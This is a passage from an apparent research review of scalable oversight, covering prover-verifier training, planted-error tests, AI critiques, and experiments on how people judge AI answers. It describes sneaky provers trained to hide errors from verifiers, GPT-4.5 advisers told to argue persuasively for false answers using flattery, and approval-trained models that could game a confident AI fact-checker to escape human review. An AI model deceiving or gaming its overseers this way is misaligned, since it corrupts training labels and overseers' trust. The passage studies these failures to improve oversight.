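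- V, if V is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V, if V is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if V is zero or negative

Each training round begins with a new verifier, which learns from correct and incorrect solutions by earlier provers. A prover then trains against this verifier. Over successive rounds, the verifiers become harder to fool and the sneaky solutions have to become subtler.

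In an early sneaky solution to a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, the prover rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later solution was for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet a gallon. The prover added up the areas correctly, but then divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounded up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate paid $100 instead of $75. Every later step follows from the wrong division, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

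In their main human experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the prover before training, from helpful provers after different rounds of training, and from a model trained only to get the right answer. The experiment did not use the sneaky solutions. Each source supplied both correct and incorrect solutions.

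As the model trained only for correctness improved, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. It had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training, its explanations were largely unintelligible. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those from before training, although it solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

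The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy was fairly high at first and fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have made people better at spotting the errors, so it probably didn't cause the fall, but fatigue could have. The paper's abstract reports the fall without this warning.

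The training also needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether the solution is correct. A developer could not calculate the reward for advice about standing desks, for example. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write solutions that are easier to check elsewhere, but they tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

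### How planted errors differ from real ones

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The planted ones were more serious on average and harder for people to find. This doesn't show that the test is conservative, because an annotator had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. The comparison left out natural bugs that nobody caught, which do the most harm in training because the model earns approval for them.

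The choice of planted errors also affects what a critic learns. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and CriticGPT learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A test built from the same kinds of planted error would not reveal this weakness.

Having a model write the errors helps only partly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes instructions for a model to draft at least three wrong solutions to a problem, rate their plausibility and submit the best. The instructions ask for conceptual mistakes and discourage simple addition errors, because strong AI systems have calculators. The result is still an error that a model predicted an AI might make, whereas a model trained on human approval tends to keep whichever errors its annotators approved. Sneaky provers come closer to this because their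 errors are also selected, but by a small verifier that may miss different things than people do.

Annotators may also behave differently when they expect planted errors. Suppose a text contains an odd detail that is four times as common in misleading texts as in sound ones. An annotator who believes that half of the texts are misleading should put the chance that this one is misleading at 80% and reject it. One who believes that only 5% are misleading should put the chance at about 17% and accept it. So if annotators know or guess that half of the texts in a test are misleading, the test will make them look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work.

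Developers can reduce this effect by hiding a few planted errors in routine work, but this makes each annotator's rate less precise. If 2% of the texts contain a planted error, an annotator has to label 5,000 texts to see 100 of them.

### What planted errors add to agreement statistics

These weaknesses limit what a test can show about errors in general, but a high false acceptance rate on planted errors is still informative. Annotators with a shared blind spot can have a perfect kappa, but if they all accept 30 of 40 planted falsehoods, the test shows that they miss 75% of such errors. A low rate is less informative, because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

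Even one planted text can change what a developer concludes from the other votes. In the earlier example with five annotators, Dawid and Skene's method wrongly labeled three polished misleading texts as acceptable, matching the votes of Cal, Dee and Eli rather than those of Ann and Ben. Suppose the developer adds one polished text known to be misleading, and again Cal, Dee and Eli accept it while Ann and Ben reject it. When the developer recalculates the error tables with this known mistake included, the votes are about 19 times as probable under the correct labels as under the wrong ones.

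This works only because the planted text fools the same people as the real texts do. If the planted text were clumsier, all five would reject it, which would further increase the method's confidence that Cal, Dee and Eli were reliable.

### Critique assistance with newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found mixed evidence on whether critiques help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than language models at answering exam questions but could improve on the models' answers by criticising them. On one set of mathematics questions, the model was right 46.09% of the time, people who criticised its answers were right 53.12% of the time, and people who instead worked from the model's critiques were right 56.25% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 answers, which would make the difference between the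 two human results only four answers. People also became more confident at each stage, though they were still wrong on more than 40% of the questions.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right. The simple forms of help it tested had no overall advantage, although in the first study, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. The paper also reanalyses data from earlier, more optimistic work and concludes that people probably did well there partly because they knew things the models did not. This knowledge advantage shrinks as models improve.

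AI critiques can help annotators catch more errors without making them more accurate overall. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 texts, of which 100 are misleading, and critiques raise the share of misleading texts they catch from 27% to 45%, as with the planted flaws in the summaries. Annotators then correctly reject 18 more texts. But if the critiques also invent faults, and this raises the share of sound texts that annotators reject from 5% to 8%, they wrongly reject 27 more. Overall accuracy falls from 88.2% to 87.3%, although a developer who is mainly worried about misleading text might still choose to use the critiques.

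A shared critique can also make annotators agree for the wrong reason. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers saw the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study raises the possibility of anchoring, in which people stay close to the first opinion they see. Four ratings cannot establish this, but the risk is serious for labeling. If a critic overlooks a falsehood, annotators who rely on that critic may all miss it too, and their agreement will rise. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could introduce new consistent biases into labels and make training worse.

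Some ways of checking critics cannot detect this problem. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators check the errors that three model judges reported in records of AI agents at work. To save effort, they see only records in which a judge flagged an error. Their checks can show how many of the reported errors are real, but little about the errors the judges missed.

Planting errors in the critiques themselves would test more directly whether wrong critiques mislead people. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses language models to spoil accurate human critiques of video captions in one respect at a time, making them inaccurate, incomplete or unhelpful about how to fix the caption, to isolate the effect of each property. A developer could give annotators similar critiques of texts with known labels and count how often a false objection makes them reject a sound text, or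 an incomplete critique makes them accept a misleading one.

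## Whether research, experience and feedback correct the errors

Most of the annotators described so far worked quickly and rarely learned whether they had been right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) names time pressure as one source of the human errors that training passes on to AI systems. Several experiments have given annotators more time, let them search the web, or let them get used to the system they were checking, but the results have been mostly disappointing.

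### An early success and a simpler explanation

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who questioned an unreliable chatbot gave better answers than either they or the chatbot gave alone. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which the chatbot is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. One group answered specialised exam questions from a test called MMLU. Another answered QuALITY reading questions, with five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

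The study was small, with five people per task answering 100 questions each. The researchers left out one person per task who had done far better unaided than the rest, because the design requires participants who know less than the model.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they did not consult the chatbot. The same pattern appeared when the study was repeated with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

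Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a chatbot gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the chatbot on the rest, they get 40 + 42 = 82 right, 12 more than the chatbot alone, but they still accept all 18 of its mistakes on the questions they could not answer. Now suppose a better chatbot gets all of the first 40 right and 54 of the other 60. The chatbot alone and the person using it both score 94, because the person copies all six of its mistakes.

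The conversations fit this explanation but do not prove it, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong however they use the chatbot. The explanation also does not work for the reading task, where people did not have time to read the whole story and so could rarely know the answer beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and result on that task. The gain there may therefore reflect some real skill at getting information out of a chatbot.

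### Questioning a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave everyone four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants chose one, questioned GPT-3.5, and then chose again, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

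| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before using the model | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The model helped people a good deal, but they would have done at least as well by accepting the answers it gave when asked directly. The shortfall from 75% was statistically significant only for the people who had not read the arguments. The finding mentioned earlier, that the arguments helped when the model was wrong, was exploratory.

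In 72 conversations, people chose the right answer although the model had earlier given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time, so they were not successful checks. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Most of the remaining 12 were lucky guesses or slips. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

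### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main experiment allowed much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each possible answer was, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave final estimates. Each person did about 16 hours of research in total.

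GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. One group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, the choices were two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word, and the first research question was what one of those words meant.

| | With research questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
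| Accuracy, all participants | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy, first wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Accuracy, second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |
| Average log-odds of the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 |

The log-odds correspond to probabilities of about 76% and 79%. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about two points in accuracy, so the research questions are unlikely to have helped by more than a point or so. In the first wave, they seem to have done slight harm. The second wave offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer and allowed more time for research. The disadvantage disappeared in that wave, although a difference would also have been harder to detect among 39 people.

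The research questions that GPT-4 suggested were often poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, only 55% were likely to do so.

Both groups were about as accurate as someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. This group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. If the difference in spread is real, it may be another sign that people in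 the main groups anchored on the AI opinion they all saw.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, despite a bonus for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues consider this a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Automation bias could lead an annotator to accept an answer without checking, while confirmation bias could lead even an annotator who checks to reach the wrong conclusion.

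Research helped somewhat. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, and in the group without research questions, the odds that people gave to the correct answer roughly doubled between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing the research. However, people could have achieved this doubling without finding any mistakes. If someone multiplied the odds of every GPT-4 answer by four, the odds of the correct answer would rise fourfold on the 36 questions GPT-4 got right and fall to a quarter on the 12 it got wrong, which gives a doubling on (geometric) average.

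Many participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One who had grown more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that the search was likely to expose a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would turn up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and never for a right one. Finding nothing should then raise the probability only to about 79% (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8)). If the search would expose nine in ten wrong answers, finding nothing should raise it to about 97%. A layperson with 20 minutes to research the law of evidence is probably closer to the first case. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks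 in human supervision of AI.

It is harder to say how much of the rise was bias. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly should, on average over many wrong answers, become less confident in them. But the experiment had only 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have got some of them wrong because the usual sources are misleading. Those sources could mislead a careful reader too.

Recchia and colleagues limit their negative result to the simple kinds of help they tested, on two-choice questions with lay judges. They say it is little evidence about stronger methods, such as a debate over several turns, and that confirmation bias may matter less for expert judges. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A newer model would be right more often, so judges who deferred to it would be too, but its remaining mistakes would not be easier to find.

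### When people choose whether to check

In ordinary use, people choose which chatbot answers to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. A warm conversational style also made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Annotators with the same habits would spend effort checking sound texts and leave misleading ones unchecked.

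Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. Searching may still have helped, because people may have searched mostly when they found a question hard. The result for other AI systems may overstate their benefit. Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, so a second system was not particularly likely to repeat them. When a model makes its own mistake, a second model may well make the same one, as Kohli found with panels of model judges.

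Searching can even make people more credulous. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online to evaluate news stories made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. The kind of material people check against may matter too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where the AI's answers were right 70% of the time, people whose supporting information came from a language model accepted more of the answers and trusted the AI more than people with other kinds of support.

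### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Annotators who work with one system for a long time might learn how reliable it is. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

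Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
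|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 people in conversations) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. They are higher in the first two experiments because the researchers gave each participant a question they were unsure about. In the third, the researchers chose the question that the participant had most confidently answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

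Without feedback, people were about as willing to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). With feedback, they followed the reliable adviser much more often. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

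Feedback can also lead people into errors. Every switch in the third experiment was from a right answer to a wrong one, so the 67% is an error rate. People who had learned that the adviser was reliable gave up a correct answer more often than people who had received no feedback (38%). With around 50 people in each group, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. People learned about the adviser's record from the feedback, but this didn't help them judge its argument. Annotators who see that a model is nearly always right could likewise become worse at catching its rare misleading answers.

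In the first experiment, people who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still switched to its answer. They also could not tell whether it had made an honest error or deliberately misled them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Feedback about whether an answer is true may therefore do little to help annotators label deception.

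The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% switched to a human adviser's. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see the models make mistakes.

### Whether true claims are easier to defend

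Jones and colleagues found that true claims were not generally more convincing than false ones. If they were, annotators could manage without feedback. In the last conversations of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 82% of people when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the combined data from all four experiments, an advantage for true claims appeared among people who were already confident. A language model was only about one percentage point more likely to persuade someone of a true claim than of a false one if they were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more likely if they were 90% confident. The advantage came mostly from people who were confident and right, since they were harder to persuade. But confidence was a poor sign of being right, as 45% of the answers that people gave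 with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

People who received no feedback did not become warier of an adviser even when they resisted its false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true claims they had initially disagreed with and 48% of the false ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. By the fifth conversation, they were still no more sceptical of the adviser that had been wrong throughout. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

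People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who called themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not. Advisers succeeded more often when they used flattery or misleading statements, although the researchers agreed only weakly on which statements were misleading (a kappa of 0.36). These are correlations, so an adviser may have flattered people partly because they were already starting to agree.

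### How a conversation differs from a labeling task

Annotators usually judge a finished text, with no replies that answer their objections or flatter them, so they could be harder to mislead than the participants in these conversations. In the third experiment, a single message that stated the supposed correct answer without arguing for it persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. But that message is a poor model of a chatbot answer, which normally includes reasons and evidence.

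Annotators who can only read a finished text also cannot question the model that wrote it. In the third experiment, true claims had an advantage in conversations but not in the bare messages, possibly because questioning an adviser exposes weak arguments. Annotators also often see texts from several models without knowing which model wrote each one, so they may be unable to learn from any single model's record.

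Paid annotators may also try harder than the participants, who earned nothing for being right and many of whom were students answering questions that had no consequences for them. The advisers had been told to persuade, whereas a model is usually not instructed to defend a falsehood, though training on approval can have a similar effect.

### What annotators would need to correct their mistakes

Extra time helps only if the annotator can find evidence that would separate a true claim from a false one. For a legal or medical question, this may mean hiring someone with the relevant training. Annotators could also investigate a claim before reading the model's case for it. For the standing-desk answer, they might be asked only whether trials have tested such desks for back pain, and write down what they find before they see the answer's figures of 1,840 office workers and 32%. None of the experiments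 above tested this approach with AI text, but it would reduce the chance that the answer influences what annotators search for.

Annotators also learn more from a search when they decide in advance what they should find if the answer is true. If they look for the desk trial in a journal or a register of trials, failing to find it there is strong evidence against the answer. A search for a page that disputes the trial will find nothing even if the answer is false, because nobody writes refutations of a trial that never happened.

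To learn from practice, annotators need correct answers soon enough to connect each one with the judgement they made. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people did not become more discerning about the adviser over repeated conversations when they weren't given correct answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind tested how the effects of assistance on fact-checking change as raters improve with practice.

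The feedback also has to include enough misleading texts. Suppose 5 of every 100 texts are misleading and an annotator accepts 40% of those. Feedback on all 100 would show the annotator two misleading texts they had accepted and 95 texts that were sound, so they might reasonably learn to trust the model more. If half of the texts in a training set were misleading, the same error rate would produce 20 such mistakes per 100 texts, and the feedback would show which features those texts share. The annotator would also need to know that misleading texts are much rarer in ordinary work, or they might start rejecting sound ones.

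Developers who have no gold labels may use the majority label as feedback instead, but this would be worse than no feedback if most annotators share a blind spot. In the earlier example of five annotators, Ann and Ben would be told that they were wrong to reject the three polished misleading texts, and might accept the next one.

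## Routing and assisting fact-checkers: the Google DeepMind experiments

An AI fact-checker may be more accurate than human annotators overall but less accurate on the cases that are hardest for it. A developer could therefore accept the AI's verdict when it is confident and ask people about the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach and compared what the AI could show the people who take over a case. One kind of help made inexperienced annotators more accurate, but it stopped helping once they had practised.

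### The sentences, the annotators and the AI fact-checker

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their example of the task is an answer about why some lakes are green, where the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" follows a mention of phosphorus and nitrogen. Annotators saw the whole answer but judged only that sentence.

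Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought needed no checking. They also reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

The annotators under test came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The annotators could search the web, and they rated each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed; the researchers counted the last three ratings as "inaccurate" in their analysis. Under the guidelines, a claim was accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Read literally, that rule would make the invented standing-desk trial count as accurate, because nobody has refuted it, though an annotator could still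 choose "unsupported".

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected relevant quotations, word for word, from the search results.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
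5. It rated the sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The researchers ran this process 50 times for each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 on average. The final verdict was the one that most of these attempts reached, and the confidence score was the share that reached it. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

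In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described the set-up as a kind of sandwich, like the one Bowman and colleagues used. The first round of results confirmed that the annotators were weaker fact-checkers than the AI:

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Individual annotators | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of annotators | 80.6% |

In this round, 475 people worked without AI help and spent a little under two and a half minutes on each sentence. The vote combined about 5.5 ratings per sentence. According to the paper's appendix, the vote was 84.7% accurate, which is still below the AI's accuracy. These overall accuracies do not measure how often each judge accepted a false sentence.

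### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

The routing rule, which Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization, has only one parameter, a threshold. If the AI's confidence is above the threshold, the rule uses the AI's verdict. Otherwise, it uses the annotators' majority vote.

With the threshold at 62%, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The second row of this table follows from the other two:

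| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of annotators' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI correctly judged about 169 of the 280 doubtful sentences, and the annotators about 200. Using the annotators' verdicts for these sentences therefore added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or the annotators could reach alone.

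The method worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. The AI's accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower on sentences it was unsure about than on those it was confident about, while the annotators' accuracy was about 11 points lower. Such a handover would help less with a panel of model judges whose errors overlap heavily, like the one Kohli tested.

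A range of thresholds below 74% improved on the AI alone. If the threshold is too high, people overrule the AI on many sentences that it labels more accurately than they do. The researchers picked 62% because it was among the best thresholds for the same 1,918 sentences, and they acknowledge that they did not set it on separate data. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences, and the reported significance test (p = 0.012) does not account for how they chose the threshold.

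### Nine ways of showing the AI's work

The AI is right on just 60.5% of the sentences it is unsure about, so if people take over only those sentences, its help might do more harm than good. But the AI may also have found a useful source, even if it drew the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of annotators for each.

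Eight of the nine combined some of the following:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the websites
- **Evidence:** the quotations the AI had selected, always shown with the search results
- **Reasoning:** the claims in the sentence and an explanation of how the evidence bore on each
- **Verdicts:** the AI's rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the reasoning was shown
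- **Confidence:** a percentage with the word "low", "medium" or "high"

For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the evidence included quotations giving the daily requirement for adults (40 mg) and the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg). The reasoning compared the two numbers and concluded that strawberries are a good source. The verdict was "accurate", with 95% confidence. An annotator who saw only the evidence had to compare the numbers and draw a conclusion without this help.

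The ninth form was a short debate, in which annotators saw one fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

The next table shows individual annotators' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences under the main forms of assistance. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the paper's regression coefficients, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant fall compared with no assistance.

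| What annotators saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | about 71% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 76–79% | about 53–57% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | about 84–87% | about 53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53%* |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | about 88% | about 43%* |
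| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 70% | about 86% | about 46%* |

Only search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped about as much when the AI was right but did much more damage when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about two in five of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared.

Jain and colleagues conclude that evidence alone helps when the AI is right and does no harm when it is wrong. The benefit is well supported, but the claim of no harm is based on a fall that was not statistically significant. For the forms without verdicts, the coefficients correspond to a loss of roughly four to eight percentage points, which would matter even though it is much smaller than the loss from reasoning and verdicts.

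Debate produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though this was not significantly worse than no assistance. Annotators relied on it little, whether or not they should have. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and debates were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, so many annotators may have ignored them.

### Why verdicts and reasoning led people astray

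People made many mistakes on these sentences without any help, so a wrong answer does not by itself show over-reliance. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the AI was wrong and its assistance made people less accurate than they would have been alone. They measured under-reliance by how often people were still wrong when the AI was right.

Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The researchers told annotators during the introduction that the AI could make mistakes. A notice above each fact-check warned that it could be misleading, and the verdicts were labelled "could be incorrect". Annotators who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did about 19 points worse than annotators without help where the AI was wrong.

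The confidence score seems to have made little difference, although it rightly indicated doubt about the AI's verdicts. It was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences, and annotators had been told they could read it as the chance that the AI was right. A person who took that literally would treat the verdict as slightly better than a coin toss. But adding the score to the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes only from about 43% to about 46%.

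Over-reliance was significant when a verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not for a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. A likely explanation is that a hurried annotator can simply agree with an argument that ends in a verdict. With quotations, annotators have to reach a verdict themselves, and may then notice that the quotations concern a different year or do not quite support the claim.

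The time people spent on each sentence loosely fits this explanation. Every form of assistance slowed them down, and evidence added a lot of time, perhaps because they opened the linked websites. But people who saw only search results took the longest and gained little, so reading time alone does not explain why evidence helped.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem in another set of experiments, where annotators could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so annotators apparently tried harder. But among those eligible for the bonus, annotators who were shown reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than annotators who had no assistance.

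The evidence-only form looks better in the bonus experiments. When both groups could earn the bonus, people with evidence did almost exactly as well on the AI's mistakes as people without it. However, their overall advantage shrank to 72.4% against 68.9% and was no longer significant. Evidence may be most useful to annotators who would otherwise do little research of their own.

### What changed when annotators had practice

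To test whether evidence would improve routing, the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence-only form and opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people rated the doubtful sentences.

That comparison is biased in favour of the assistance. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, whereas many of the assisted annotators had since practised the task. The assisted annotators also supplied slightly more ratings per sentence, which tends to make a majority vote more accurate. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

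A later round made a fairer comparison by running one unassisted and three assisted experiments at the same time, with the same pool of more experienced people. Unassisted individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The table shows overall accuracy when the AI decided the confident sentences and a majority vote decided the 280 doubtful ones:

| Help for annotators | Overall accuracy |
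|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still beat the AI alone, but adding evidence brought almost no further improvement. On the doubtful sentences, the fullest form of assistance lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, which was statistically significant. The same assistance had seemed, if anything, slightly helpful for the less experienced annotators.

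Copying a less accurate adviser lowers the accuracy of better annotators more. If an annotator who is 74.1% accurate copied an adviser that is 60.5% accurate on about 30% of the sentences, and the copying was unrelated to who was right, the annotator's accuracy would fall to 70.0%. An annotator who starts at 67.3% would lose only about two points by copying as often, and a few useful quotations could make up for that.

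It is less certain that practice caused the improvement. Annotators rated about 13 sentences an hour in the later round, compared with 25 in the first, so they may have done better partly because they took more time. Three of the four later experiments also gave them more to read, which would have slowed them anyway. Some may have seen the same sentences in an earlier round. Whatever the cause, the form of assistance that worked best for one group of annotators did not help a more accurate group from the same pool, so a developer would need to repeat the test as annotators improve.

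The researchers also tried matching the form of assistance to the AI's confidence, for instance by showing evidence where the AI was least confident and verdicts where it was somewhat more confident. This did no better than using one form throughout. They suggest building assistants that teach annotators to check facts, but did not test one.

### Mistakes that routing leaves unchecked

The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so no annotator saw them and its wrong verdicts stood. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

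A high confidence score means that repeated attempts by one model agreed. If a false claim appears on several respectable-looking websites, most of the attempts may find it and accept it. Running the model more times would then give a more precise estimate of the agreement but would not expose the mistake, for the same reason that adding annotators does not correct a bias they share.

The risk is probably greater for text from a model trained to win approval. If a company used the combined verdicts as a reward, the model could score well by writing false sentences that the AI fact-checker confidently accepts, and the routing rule would not send those sentences to people. The number of confident mistakes could then rise above 125 while the doubtful set looked as well labeled as before.

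A developer could look for such mistakes by sending a random sample of the confident sentences to experts. At the error rate in this study, a sample of 200 sentences would contain about 15 mistakes. That is enough to notice a large rise in the error rate, but not enough to learn much about a rare kind of falsehood.

The sentences in this study were ordinary chatbot output with whatever errors Gemini happened to make, and none were written to deceive. The researchers also judged single sentences because gold labels for whole answers were harder to collect. This method cannot catch an answer that misleads by omission, such as the version of the standing-desk answer that leaves out the relapse.

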